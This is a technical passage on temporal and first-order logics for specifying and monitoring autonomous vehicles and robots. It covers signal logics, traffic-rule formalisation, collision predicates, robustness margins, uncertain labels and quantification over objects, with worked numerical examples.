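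Bakhirkin and colleagues designed *Signal First-Order Logic* (SFO) for such cases. It has variables for times and for values, addition and subtraction, comparisons with <, and quantifiers over both kinds of variable. The expression f(t + c) stands for the value of f at time t + c. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, state the requirement at a time t as follows:

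↑b(t) → ∃r ∃c ∈ [0, 10] ∀d ∈ [0, 8]: |f(t + c + d) − r| ≤ 0.5

If b switches on at t, there must be some level r and some delay c of at most 10 such that f stays within 0.5 of r for the 8 time units after the delay. In the worked example, b switches on at times 1 and 12. After time 1, f settles exactly at level 1 within 2 time units. After time 12, it keeps swinging. The 8-unit stretch where it varies least runs from time 19 to time 27, and there it ranges from 1.75 to 3.0. The best level for that stretch is the midpoint, 2.375, but f gets as far as 0.625 from it, so the requirement fails by 0.125.

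In STL, a long "or" over candidate levels, say 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, only approximates ∃r. A signal that swings between 1.875 and 2.875 meets the requirement, but only with r = 2.375, which is not on the list. A finer list would still miss other signals.

Some level r lies within 0.5 of every value in the stretch exactly when no two of those values differ by more than 1, so we can drop r and write |f(t + c + d) − f(t + c + e)| ≤ 1 for all d and e in [0, 8]. This formula still compares the signal's values at two different times, a comparison that STL lacks.

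SFO has no temporal operators because its time variables make them unnecessary. Bakhirkin and colleagues also show that STL, which keeps the operators, is exactly as expressive as SFO once it has quantifiers over times and values, so the extra power comes from the variables.

The industrial example is DDR2, a standard for computer memory. When a timing signal called the strobe falls, at least a certain *setup time* must have passed since the data signal last fell. STL can express this requirement if the setup time is constant. But in DDR2 the setup time is a base value of 150 picoseconds plus a correction that depends on how steeply the two signals are changing. The formula therefore has to measure two durations during the run and compute the setup time from them.

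*Freeze quantifiers* are a smaller addition, used in the language STL*, that store a signal's current value for comparison with later ones. To express "After an alarm, the robot returns within 30 seconds to within half a metre of where it was", the formula stores x as x* at the alarm and then requires F[0,30] |x − x*| ≤ 0.5. Freeze quantifiers can also describe local maxima and growing oscillations. They can store only the signal's value at that moment, whereas r in the SFO formula can be any number. According to Chalupa and colleagues, SFO is strictly more expressive than STL* and can, for instance, express constraints on a signal's exact rate of change that STL* cannot.

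### Comparing times

Time limits on operators come from *metric temporal logic* (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990. Its first-order counterpart adds a distance d(i, j), the time between positions i and j. Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2019), in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, define "p until q, within 5 time units" as

∃j: i < j ∧ d(i, j) < 5 ∧ q(j) ∧ ∀k (i < k < j → p(k)).

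Every MTL formula, like every LTL formula, has a first-order translation. But some first-order formulas have no MTL equivalent, so Kamp's theorem does not carry over to MTL.

An example shows where the difficulty comes from. After somebody presses an emergency button, a robot arm must stop and then lock, all within 5 seconds of the press. With variables this is direct:

∀i: button(i) → ∃j > i ∃k > j: stop(j) ∧ lock(k) ∧ d(i, k) < 5

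The natural MTL formula is G (button → F[0,5) (stop ∧ F[0,5) lock)), where [0,5) means "in less than 5 seconds". It accepts an arm that stops 4 seconds after the press and locks 8 seconds after the press, because the inner operator measures its 5 seconds from the stop. The first-order formula measures from the press because the variable i still refers to it. A freeze quantifier that stores the time of the press would also work. Sometimes a different MTL formula is enough, but Yoram Hirshfeld and Alexander Rabinovich proved that over continuous time no finite set of extra operators lets MTL express every such first-order formula.

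The size of the gap depends on how one observes the system:

| Observation | MTL compared with first-order logic with distance | What makes them equal |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at equal intervals | Equal | Nothing further |
| Continuous | Weaker | A bound on the length of runs, operators that count events within a time unit, or fractional time limits |
| Events with timestamps | Weaker, even on runs of bounded length | Two new operators from Ho and colleagues, plus fractional time limits if runs are unbounded |

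When samples are equally spaced in time, there is no gap, because every time distance is a fixed number of steps, which the order of positions already determines. One can even remove the time limits and use only LTL's next operator. *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* (2017) points out that this works for STL over sampled signals but can be very inefficient. For example, at ten samples a second, F[0,10] covers 101 samples and G[0,8] covers 81, so writing out F[0,10] G[0,8] p directly repeats p 8,181 times.

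### Operators or variables

Temporal operators are the better default for requirements whose tests each concern a single state and whose time limits are constants. The formulas are shorter, and a program can later translate them into quantified formulas with little computation. Translating in the other direction can lengthen the formula by a tower of exponentials. Klimek recommends specifying behaviour in temporal logic and translating it when a first-order theorem prover would be useful, since provers such as Vampire and E have a larger and more mature set of tools around them.

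Variables are useful when a requirement refers back to an earlier value or moment, but they also allow mistakes in the order of quantifiers. If ∃r moves to the front of the stabilisation formula, before "for every t", the signal must settle at the same level every time b switches on. If ∀d comes before ∃c, every signal passes, because r can be the value of f at t + 9 and c can be 9 − d for each d, so the formula only examines that one moment. The second mistake is just as easy to make with temporal operators, by writing G[0,8] F[0,10] instead of F[0,10] G[0,8], but the first is possible only in a language with a variable for r.

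Both notations are awkward for describing the shape of a signal. For example, a requirement might say that an aircraft's heading must not oscillate with a period below 3 seconds for more than 10 seconds. A formula about values at individual times has to spell out what an oscillation looks like. Mandrioli and colleagues, who give this example, propose a logic with tests on the frequencies in a signal.

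Many requirements on real vehicles can be written without variables. Chalupa and colleagues tested their SFO monitor on six properties, three for a delivery drone flying among other drones and three for a simulated F-16 fighter jet. Five can be written in STL, including the most complicated one, which requires the jet to climb to at least 700 m within 10 seconds of dropping below 500 m and stay there for another 10 seconds. The exception is the drone's smoothness requirement, which limits how much its velocity may change between consecutive samples, 0.1 seconds apart. It can also be written in STL if a programmer computes the acceleration beforehand and supplies it as another signal. The formula then contains a simple test on one state, but its correctness depends on the program that computes the acceleration.

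## Choosing predicates and atomic propositions

The temporal operators in a formula only combine the results of tests on states. Engineers decide separately what those tests measure, and a different choice can change whether a run satisfies the same formula.

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, have a name for each of these jobs. *Codification* means writing down the logical form of a rule, and *concretisation* means defining what its predicates measure. Their example comes from the German traffic code. When a driver changes to the left lane to overtake, "no following road user shall be endangered". Codifying this takes one line:

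G (begin-overtaking → safe-distance-rear)

Most of the paper is about making the overtaking rule concrete, which requires defining when overtaking begins and how many metres are safe. Even defining "endangered" required legal research. German courts and legal commentaries allow an overtaking car to make the driver behind slow down, as long as that driver can do so safely.

Codification can also go wrong. The same law tells the driver to move back to the right lane "as soon as possible", which Rizaldi and colleagues wrote as G (merging ↔ safe-to-return). A test run from an automated driving controller violated the formula because in some states the car could safely return but was not starting to merge. Replacing ↔ with → makes the run satisfy the formula, but a run in which the car never leaves the left lane also satisfies it.

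Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, use the same distinction but define "overtaking" differently. Rizaldi and colleagues define it as changing lane, passing another car and returning, while German court rulings count passing alone as overtaking. Esterle and colleagues describe passing as a sequence in which one car is behind another, then to its left, then in front. In their earlier work the same sequence meant overtaking, but they later redefined the areas called "behind", "left" and "in front" to partly overlap, so it now means passing.

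### From states to facts

The simplest atomic propositions are regions of space. In *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a robot moves between two rooms with a sliding door, and each target proposition is true exactly when the robot's position lies in the target region. The environment supplies the facts that position doesn't determine, such as whether the door is open or which target the robot should visit next. The label of a state combines these with the facts about position. For example, the door region is an obstacle only while the door is closed.

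Someone still has to define the regions. In *Specification-Driven Planning for Safe Autonomy*, a draft doctoral thesis, Kapoor (2025) describes rectangular zones by their lower and upper bounds in two directions. Kapoor warns that writing these bounds by hand is error-prone, and that small inaccuracies can make a robot too cautious or not cautious enough.

Thresholds on measured quantities raise the same difficulty, because the law often gives no number. A German driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle being overtaken. Esterle and colleagues found a court ruling that set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and used it for cars too because they had no better figure. Several rules have exceptions for dense traffic, but no official density was available for automated cars, so they defined dense traffic as at least eight other vehicles within 20 m.

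Relations between objects need thresholds too. In the same rule set, "near" means closer than 5 m in the rule for merging in turn and closer than 3 m in the rule for a car being overtaken. Both formulas use the same word, so a reader who sees only the formulas would assume the test is the same.

Events are harder to label because they involve more than one state. A single position cannot show that a car has just changed lanes. Either the state has to include some memory of earlier states, or a program has to go through the log before anyone evaluates the formula. Rizaldi and colleagues take the second route. Their program searches a recorded run for four moments:

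- t1: the car touches the lane divider.
- t2: it is completely in the left lane.
- t3: it touches the divider again.
- t4: it is completely back in the right lane.

If the program finds t1 and t2 but no return, it discards them. A car that cuts in front of another and then stays in the left lane therefore does not count as having overtaken, and the rule against endangering the traffic behind does not apply to it. The label at t1 also depends on what happens later, which is acceptable for a recording, but a monitor inside the car could not compute it in time.

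A program must interpret sensor readings before any of these tests can run. The small robot in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) has a laser scanner that delivers about five sets of points a second. The robot's software checks for points in zones ahead to decide whether the robot can drive straight on.

### Predicates learned from images

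Facts such as "the gripper is holding the object" have no obvious formula in terms of pixels. One solution is to train a classifier for each fact, but then adding a new fact to the specification means training another classifier. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings instead. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and similar scenes tend to get similar lists. The engineer supplies reference images of, say, an object in the gripper. The predicate is true when the embedding of the current camera image is within a distance ε of at least one reference embedding.

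The threshold ε comes from calibration runs, in which the true answer is known at every step. One option is to choose the value with the highest F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms. Another is to limit missed events by recording the largest distance at which the fact was still true in each calibration run, sorting these distances and picking one near the top. With 19 runs and an accepted error rate of 10%, this is the 18th smallest distance. The limit on missed events holds only if later runs resemble the calibration runs.

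In a simple navigation task, the predicates and formulas for reaching and avoiding regions had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85 and agreed with the true state more than 96% of the time. The F1 score is more informative than the agreement rate if the events are rare, because a detector that never fires would then also agree most of the time. On recordings of real robot arms, the mean F1 score was 0.81, against 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model from 2024. A current model would be a harder baseline to beat. The F1 score was lower, at 0.59, on a simulated task in which a robot sorts blocks by colour.

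The threshold that limits misses raised the share of true arrivals detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of reported arrivals that were real from 87% to 79%. Kapoor and colleagues call this the safety-oriented choice. It suits a region the robot must avoid, where a missed entry is worse than a false alarm. It is the wrong choice for a goal, because the monitor reports more arrivals that have not happened.

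### What counts as a collision

German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop if the car in front brakes hard, but it doesn't fix that distance in metres. Rizaldi and colleagues calculate it from the vehicles' speeds, reaction time and braking rate. A vehicle at speed v covers vδ during its reaction time δ and another v²/(2b) while braking at rate b. If the vehicle in front has speed w and brakes equally hard, it travels w²/(2b) before it stops, so the gap can be smaller by that amount.

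Their example uses δ = 1 s and b = 8 m/s². A car at 16.7 m/s behind one at 11.1 m/s then needs a gap of 26.4 m, of which 16.7 m is due to the reaction time. Esterle and colleagues counted many more unsafe gaps in recorded traffic than an earlier study did, and they attribute the difference to including the reaction time.

The robot on the line shows how much the verdict depends on the definition. Suppose it has the same reaction time and brakes as those cars. Its stopping distance is then 2.25 m at 2 m/s and 0.62 m at 0.6 m/s. The table gives the verdicts for two runs along the same line, both sampled once a second.

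| "Collision" means | Run at 2 m/s (closest sample 1.22 m) | Run at 0.6 m/s (closest sample 0.73 m) |
|---|---|---|
| contact | no collision | no collision |
| closer than 1 m | no collision | collision |
| closer than the stopping distance | collision | no collision |

The fixed-clearance rule and the stopping-distance rule each accept the run that the other rejects, so neither is stricter overall. The fixed clearance doesn't account for speed, and the stopping distance allows a slow robot to pass very close to obstacles. Obstacle A is beside the robot's path, so a rule that measured the stopping distance only along the path would accept both runs.

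Even contact, which looks like the least arbitrary choice of predicate, needs a definition. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that an informal ban on collisions leaves open whether a slow bump counts.

### Avoidance among moving obstacles

No robot can guarantee "never any contact" when other things move. If it has stopped in a corner and a forklift drives into it, there was nothing more it could do. One way to rescue the guarantee is to assume that obstacles behave reasonably. Mitsch and colleagues instead let obstacles move in any way they like up to a maximum speed V, and weaken the requirement so that it covers only collisions for which the robot is to blame. They compare four versions:

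| Version | What must hold at every moment | Assumptions about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | distance > 0 | they never move |
| Passive safety | if the robot is moving, distance > 0 | speed at most V |
| Passive friendly safety | if the robot is moving, distance > V²/(2b) + τV | speed at most V, braking at least b, reaction time at most τ |
| Passive orientation safety | if the robot is moving, distance > 0, unless the obstacle was out of view and the robot stayed within the area it could observe | speed at most V |

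In temporal logic, passive safety is G (moving → ¬contact). This formula allows a forklift to hit a stationary robot, even if the robot has just crossed the forklift's path and stopped too close for the driver to brake in time. Passive friendly safety rules out such stops by requiring the robot to leave enough room for the obstacle to stop. A forklift that drives at 3 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and has a driver who reacts within a second needs 6 m, of which 3 m is for reacting and 3 m for braking. Mitsch and colleagues also prove that an obstacle with this much room *can* stop without contact, though the driver is responsible for actually stopping.

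Passive orientation safety is for robots that cannot see in every direction. On a road with lanes, for example, a robot might be responsible for what is in front and to the sides, while vehicles behind must avoid hitting it.

A robot that never moves satisfies all four versions if nothing is touching it at the start. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove that their robots can reach waypoints and cross intersections. They checked the proofs with a theorem prover, and the results hold for all values of the speeds, braking rates and delays. The proofs don't show that a particular robot behaves like the model.

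### What happens between the samples

The formula ∀o G ¬near(r, o) is true over the six states of the running example, because every sampled distance to A is at least 1.22 m. But the requirement is about the robot's motion, which violates it between samples. The robot passes A at a distance of 0.7 m, halfway between s2 and s3, and is closer than 1 m for 0.71 seconds, from x = 4.29 to x = 5.71.

Faster sampling helps. Chandler and colleagues' robot scans five times a second. At that rate, the samples would be 0.4 m apart, and two of them would be 0.73 m from A. For this path, any interval shorter than 0.71 seconds would reveal the violation. The interval would have to be shorter still if the robot only just grazed an obstacle, so no single rate is fast enough for every path.

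If the robot never exceeds speed v and the samples are Δt apart, it is always within vΔt/2 of a sampled position, which is 1 m here. We can therefore enlarge each obstacle's forbidden zone from 1 m to 2 m and check the samples against that. If all of them pass, the robot was never closer than 1 m to an obstacle, even between samples. The run now fails at s2 and s3, as it should. If obstacles can move at up to 1.5 m/s, the zone has to grow by another 0.75 m.

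Some safe runs also fail under the 2 m limit. An obstacle 1.5 m to the side of the path at x = 5 would be 1.80 m from the robot in s2 and s3, so the run would fail even though the robot never comes closer than 1.5 m. Sampling five times a second would reduce the extra clearance from 1 m to 0.2 m.

Another remedy is to fill in the missing values by interpolation. Chalupa and colleagues note that the result then depends on the interpolation method. It also depends on which quantity we interpolate. The distance to A is 1.22 m in both s2 and s3, so interpolating linearly between those distances gives 1.22 m throughout and misses the violation. If we interpolate the robot's position and then compute the distance, we find the 0.7 m.

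Mitsch and colleagues avoid samples. Their model describes motion by differential equations and control decisions as separate steps, with at most a time ε between decisions. The motion may stop after any length of time, and the safety condition must hold wherever it stops, so a proof covers every moment between decisions. The delay ε affects which speeds are safe. The planning method that inspired their model allows any speed up to √(2 × distance × braking rate), which is 2 m/s for an obstacle 1 m ahead and brakes of 2 m/s². But if the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, it travels 0.4 m before braking and needs 1.4 m in total to stop.

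### Margins

True and false are crude answers when the test is a comparison of numbers. A *margin* says by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. Tumova and colleagues give the standard rules:

- A test f ≥ c has the margin f − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And", "for every" and "always" take the minimum.
- "Or", "for some" and "eventually" take the maximum.

For the robot on the line, the margin of avoidance is the smallest sampled distance to either obstacle minus 1 m, or 1.22 − 1 = 0.22. The margin of "eventually x ≥ 9.5" comes from the state with the largest x, s5, and is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5. The whole requirement has the smaller of these margins, 0.22. A formula is true if its margin is positive and false if it is negative. If every measured distance is wrong by less than 0.22 m, avoidance still holds at the sampled moments. Between samples, however, the avoidance margin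 falls to −0.3.

The rules also work for embeddings. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples, the formula requires that the gripper never hold the object, and the distances from the reference images in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last distance exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the margin is about −0.02, and the gripper has in fact taken hold of the object in that frame. Unlike 0.22 m, this margin has no physical meaning.

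Planners can use margins to choose between actions. Kapoor's thesis tests this on three large robot models, SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer, which find objects in simulated homes. Each robot had to stay out of randomly placed 1 m² zones. A simple motion model predicted where each action would lead, and the software either blocked actions that would violate the formula or made actions with poor margins less likely. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, followed by the percentage that completed the task.

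| Robot model | No intervention | Violations blocked | Weighted by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 72.0%, 82.5% | 100%, 72.5% | 93.0%, 76.0% |
| Flare | 75.5%, 82.0% | 100%, 81.0% | 83.0%, 82.5% |
| PoliFormer | 77.0%, 82.5% | 100%, 78.5% | 87.5%, 83.5% |

Weighting by margin reduced task success less, but between 7% and 17% of the runs still entered a forbidden zone. If the agent must never enter one, blocking is the better match. The 100% result depends on an accurate motion model, which is easier to get in a simulator than in a house.

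Margins can also guide training. In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) recorded 100 runs of a learned driver in the video game Mario Kart and computed the margins for three rules. They then changed the rewards, for example by penalising speeding, and retrained the driver.

| Rule | Runs that satisfied it | Total margin | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below the speed limit | 30% → 83% | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
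| After leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| Finish a lap within 1,100 steps | 86% → 100% | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |

The totals can be misleading. Before retraining, the speed rule had an average margin of only −0.13 per run, although 70% of the runs broke the limit, because runs well under the limit offset the violations. The worst run under the track rule was as bad after retraining as before, even though 99% of the runs now passed. "Finished" is either true or false, so the lap rule has no real margin. Each run scored 1 or 0, and the total only counts successes.

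Even for a single run, the margin reflects only the worst moment. A robot that once comes as close as 1.22 m to an obstacle gets the same margin, 0.22, as one that stays 1.22 m from a wall for an hour. A learning program that maximises the margin is not rewarded for improving any other part of the run.

Margins also mix units. Suppose the robot must reach the goal within 5.1 seconds and arrives after 5, with 0.1 seconds to spare. The margin of the whole requirement is then the smaller of 0.22 (metres) and 0.1 (seconds), which is 0.1. If the log records time in milliseconds, the 0.1 becomes 100 and the margin is 0.22 again. Chalupa and colleagues recommend dividing each quantity by its known operating range. This removes the units, but the choice of range then determines which requirement looks tightest.

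### How many propositions to use

If "collision" and "goal" are the only propositions, a run that passes obstacles at 1.01 m gets the same labels as one that passes them at 5 m, so no formula can distinguish the two runs. These propositions also cannot express passive safety, because they don't record whether the robot is moving. Passive safety requires the propositions "moving" and "contact".

Each added proposition doubles the number of possible labels. Tumova and colleagues' eight propositions for the office robot allow 2⁸ = 256. Many of these can never occur, because five of the propositions are rooms and the robot is in at most one room at a time, which leaves 6 × 2³ = 48. A program that works with all the combinations will spend time on impossible states, such as the robot being in the kitchen and the closet at once, unless they are explicitly excluded.

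Fine distinctions are worth adding where the requirement depends on them. To treat a bump differently from a near miss, an engineer needs separate propositions for contact and for a distance below 1 m. Twenty propositions for twenty distances would define about a million labels, but only 21 could occur because a robot within 1 m is also within 2 m. A numerical predicate is simpler in that case and also provides a margin.

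### Wrong and uncertain labels

Some of the labels a monitor receives will be wrong, and an error rate that is acceptable for a single state can be too high for a formula that quantifies over many states. Suppose a detector falsely reports a collision in one state out of 1,000. At five states a second, an hour of driving contains 18,000 states, so we expect 18 false reports, and a single one makes the monitor evaluate G ¬collision as false. Similarly, one false report of "goal" makes it evaluate F goal as true.

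If the error has a known limit, extra clearance can compensate for it. With a position error of up to 0.3 m, the robot should keep a measured distance of at least 1.3 m from obstacles. The run on the line violates this in s2 and s3. Mitsch and colleagues prove that their robots stay safe under bounded sensor errors of this kind. Extra clearance doesn't help with an obstacle that the sensors miss, because there is no measured distance to correct.

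Sometimes the system can detect that a reading is missing. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) builds monitors from logic gates with a third value, "unknown". Under the logician Stephen Kleene's rules, "false and unknown" is false, "true or unknown" is true, and "true and unknown" is unknown. If the robot loses its reading in s3, avoidance is unknown, since the other five states pass and s3 could pass or fail. Reaching the goal is still true because the goal holds in s5.

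Other methods attach probabilities to labels. A common shortcut is to treat a label as certain once its probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a robot that believes each of three regions is free of danger with probability 0.8 will treat a route through all three as safe. If the regions are independent, the route has only a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of being safe. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a planning method that instead considers all the uncertain labels together and allows for errors in the robot's beliefs about them.

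Tumova and colleagues describe logics that put uncertainty into the predicate, for example by limiting the risk that a test fails. This limit applies to each state separately. If a robot has a 95% chance of being far enough from obstacles in each of six states, and the errors are independent, its chance of being far enough in all six is about 74%.

A robot can also try to reduce its uncertainty. In *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025), the agent chooses what to observe as well as how to move. Besides carrying out its task, it may try to find out whether its trajectory has satisfied a formula, which it cannot determine directly from partial observations.

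Wrong labels also affect programs that infer a formula from example runs. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) group each recorded run with the runs that differ from it in a few labels. Their program searches for the shortest formula consistent with at least one run in each group. In their tests, it recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. However, this tolerance can hide real safety violations. If the program may correct one label per run, a demonstration with one real collision still counts as an example of G ¬collision.

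## Quantifying over objects

The formula ∀o G ¬near(r, o) includes the quantifier over objects that is only implicit in the proposition "collision". It means that the robot r keeps clear of every object o in every state, however many objects there are.

A formula with object variables can also follow a particular object through time. Suppose a hospital robot must return every meal tray it collects:

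∀t G (collected(t) → F returned(t))

If the robot collects two trays and then returns only one, this formula is false. The formula G (collected → F returned), with propositions for "the robot collects a tray" and "the robot returns a tray", is true, because its propositions don't distinguish between trays. Adding a proposition "no tray is outstanding" and requiring that it eventually holds after each collection would catch the missing tray, but a robot that always collects a new tray before returning the last one would also violate this requirement, even if it returned every tray.

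### Expanding the quantifier

For a fixed, finite list of objects, we can turn the first-order formula into a propositional one by *expansion*. With obstacles A and B, this takes two steps from the original formula:

1. ∀o G ¬near(r, o)
2. G ¬near(r, A) ∧ G ¬near(r, B), because "for every" over two things is an "and"
3. G ¬near_A ∧ G ¬near_B, where near_A and near_B are atomic propositions

A third obstacle would add a third part to the formula.

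The number of propositions depends on the number of arguments. With n objects, each of a predicate's k arguments can be any of the n, so the predicate becomes nᵏ propositions. In near(r, o) the robot is fixed and only o varies, which gives n. For predicates such as behind(a, b) and between(a, b, c), the numbers grow faster:

| Vehicles | Propositions from a two-place predicate | Propositions from a three-place predicate |
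|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Computing 400 truth values for each state is easy, but it is much harder for a program to consider every possible label, because 400 propositions allow 2⁴⁰⁰ labels, a number with 121 digits. The formula also grows, because m nested quantifiers over n objects produce nᵐ copies of whatever they enclose.

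The 400 pairs include each vehicle paired with itself, which is a common source of mistakes. The formula ∀a ∀b G (distance(a, b) ≥ 2) is false in any scene that contains a vehicle, because a vehicle's distance from itself is 0. Adding the condition a ≠ b leaves 380 ordered pairs, or 190 if the order doesn't matter.

*Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication* (Saz, Xu and Fekri, 2026) limits the growth by describing two objects at a time. For an ordered pair, a one-place predicate such as "is a vehicle" gives two propositions, one per object. A two-place predicate such as "is left of" also gives two, one per direction. Three predicates therefore give six propositions and 2⁶ = 64 complete descriptions of a pair. Each further predicate multiplies that number by four.

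Expansion is harmless when the objects are few and known in advance, as on the grid with bombs. It fails when objects appear during the run, because nobody can write their names into the formula beforehand. An engineer can reserve, say, 20 numbered slots for them, but the formula then doesn't cover the 21st object. If the software reuses a slot, a requirement about "the same object" may treat two different objects as one.

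Unbounded values also cause problems when a requirement refers to a value from an earlier state, because the formula would need a separate proposition for each possible value, and there may be infinitely many. A comparison within one state, such as "vehicle a has waited less time than vehicle b", needs only one proposition to record the result. The same problem arises with the amounts and file names in a software agent's calls.

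### Object quantifiers in disguise

Many robotics papers use propositional logic but attach indices to their propositions. Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, specify a team of robots this way. Their formula joins its parts with a large "and" that runs over goals j, robots i and obstacles j. With quantifiers, its first two requirements are:

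- ∀ goal j: F reached(j)
- ∀ robot i ∀ obstacle j: G (observes(i, j) → ¬X in-cell-of(i, j))

The second line means that a robot that observes an obstacle must not be in the obstacle's cell at the next step. For three robots, four goals and ten obstacles, the two lines stand for 4 + 30 = 34 separate formulas.

Other quantifiers are implicit in the propositions. A goal counts as reached when *some* robot reaches it. A third requirement is that robot i must wait or replan when its communication proposition is true, which happens when *some* other robot comes within range. Since this proposition has no index for the other robot, the formula cannot specify which robot to give way to.

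The obstacle index is also less propositional than it looks, because the robots don't know the obstacles at the start. Each robot adds obstacles to its own map as it discovers them, then replans. The conjunction therefore ranges over a list of obstacles that nobody could have written out in advance.

The opposite disguise occurs as well. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, reproduce an earlier LTL version of a rule from the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers to give way to pedestrians who have started to cross a junction:

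G (watch(AV, JC, RU) ∧ cross(RU, JC) → give-way(AV, JC))

Here AV is the autonomous vehicle, JC the junction and RU the road users. LTL has no variables, so cross(RU, JC) is a single atomic proposition, even though the formula looks first-order. The labelling function determines whether it means that one particular road user is crossing or that any road user is.

### Traffic rules about vehicles and maps

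Traffic rules need quantified variables because the number of vehicles varies. Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, write these rules in the form "always, for all vehicles and objects, if a condition holds now, then a constraint holds in the next state". The objects include traffic lights and signs. Some quantifiers also range over parts of the map, which is a network of road segments with lengths, speed limits and priorities. The last column gives the number of copies after expansion for 20 vehicles, 50 segments and 4 stop signs.

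| Rule | Formula | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | G ∀c ∀e (c is on segment e → X speed(c) ≤ limit(e)) | 1,000 |
| Following distance | G ∀c ∀d (d is ahead on c's route → X braking-distance(c) ≤ distance(c, d)) | 400 |
| All-way stop | G ∀c ∀s ∀d ∀t (c waits at sign s, d waits at sign t of the same junction, and d has waited longer → X speed(c) = 0) | 6,400 |

Bozga and Sifakis assume that the set of objects in a run is finite, so we could expand the rules for any particular run into formulas that name each object. Keeping the variables lets one proof cover any number of vehicles. In their design, a coordinating program assigns each vehicle a stretch of free road that doesn't overlap with any other vehicle's. If every vehicle can brake within its stretch at the start of a control cycle, every vehicle can still do so at the end. This argument doesn't use the number of vehicles, whereas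 the expanded formulas would need one proof for 20 vehicles and another for 21.

Schwammberger and Alves's *Urban Spatial Logic for Traffic Rules* lets the set of objects change. A state is a snapshot of the traffic, and explicit operations add objects to the snapshot or remove them. A pedestrian who wants to cross appears as a "static object" that covers the width of the road, like a temporary crosswalk. For moving traffic, a variable c stands for any road user other than the car under consideration. There is a potential collision if the space c occupies or plans to use overlaps with the car's planned path. If this is true for any c, the car gives up its planned path and waits.

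The logic distinguishes static objects less finely than cars, since one name, such as "stop", can refer to several signs at different positions. If a programmer enters two pedestrians under the same name, a formula can express "there is a pedestrian ahead" but not "the pedestrian who was ahead has crossed". The logic also evaluates formulas over a finite view around the car, so traffic beyond that view does not affect whether they hold.

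### Which objects "every" covers

A quantifier's *domain* is the set of objects it ranges over. ∀o G and G ∀o are equivalent if the domain is the same in every state, but they can give different results if objects appear or disappear.

Suppose a person, C, comes round a corner in s3 and stands at (8, 0.6). In s4 the robot is 0.6 m away. Whether "keep at least 1 m from everything" is true depends on the domain:

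| Formula | Domain | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| ∀o G ¬near(r, o) | objects present in s0: A and B | true |
| G ∀o ¬near(r, o) | objects present in each state: A and B, then also C | false |
| G ∀o ¬near(r, o), with a detector that misses C | objects detected in each state: A and B | true |

In a safety requirement, "every pedestrian" usually means everyone present at any time in the run, though it can also mean only those present now or only those the sensors detected. The software can evaluate only the last of these readings.

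A fixed domain can represent a changing one if it contains every object that will ever appear and a predicate marks which objects are present at each moment. The requirement becomes ∀o G (present(o) → ¬near(r, o)). This works for a recording, where the full list of objects is available, but a monitor in a moving vehicle has to extend the list as new objects appear.

Objects that have left the frame also complicate the wording of requirements. In the logic STPL, described below, a test on an attribute of an object is false if the object isn't in the current frame. Once C has left, "the distance to C is at least 1 m" is therefore false, but "it is not the case that the distance to C is below 1 m" is true, even though the two sentences are equivalent while C is present.

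### Following an object from frame to frame

Engineers can write requirements for a vehicle's perception system in terms of the objects it detects. *Timed Quality Temporal Logic* (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, quantifies over the objects that a classifier finds in video frames and refers to their attributes, such as class and confidence. It can require that an object keep its class, but it cannot describe overlap or occlusion, so it has no way to require that an object not jump across the picture between frames.

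Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, added a logic of regions to TQTL. The result is *Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic* (STPL). Its object quantifiers range over the objects in the current frame, and it can store the time at which a quantifier picked an object. One of their requirements is that a newly detected object get a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. Their formula has two parts, which apply to every object o in every frame:

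- If o has no class, there is a later frame, at most one second away, from which point on *some* object with o's identifier is in the picture and has a class.
- If o has a class, then in all later frames *every* object with o's identifier has the same class.

The word "some" makes the first part stricter than the requirement. An object that gets its class in time and later leaves the picture violates the formula, because no object then has o's identifier. Replacing "some object with o's identifier has a class" with "every object with o's identifier has a class" would solve this. The second part already uses "every".

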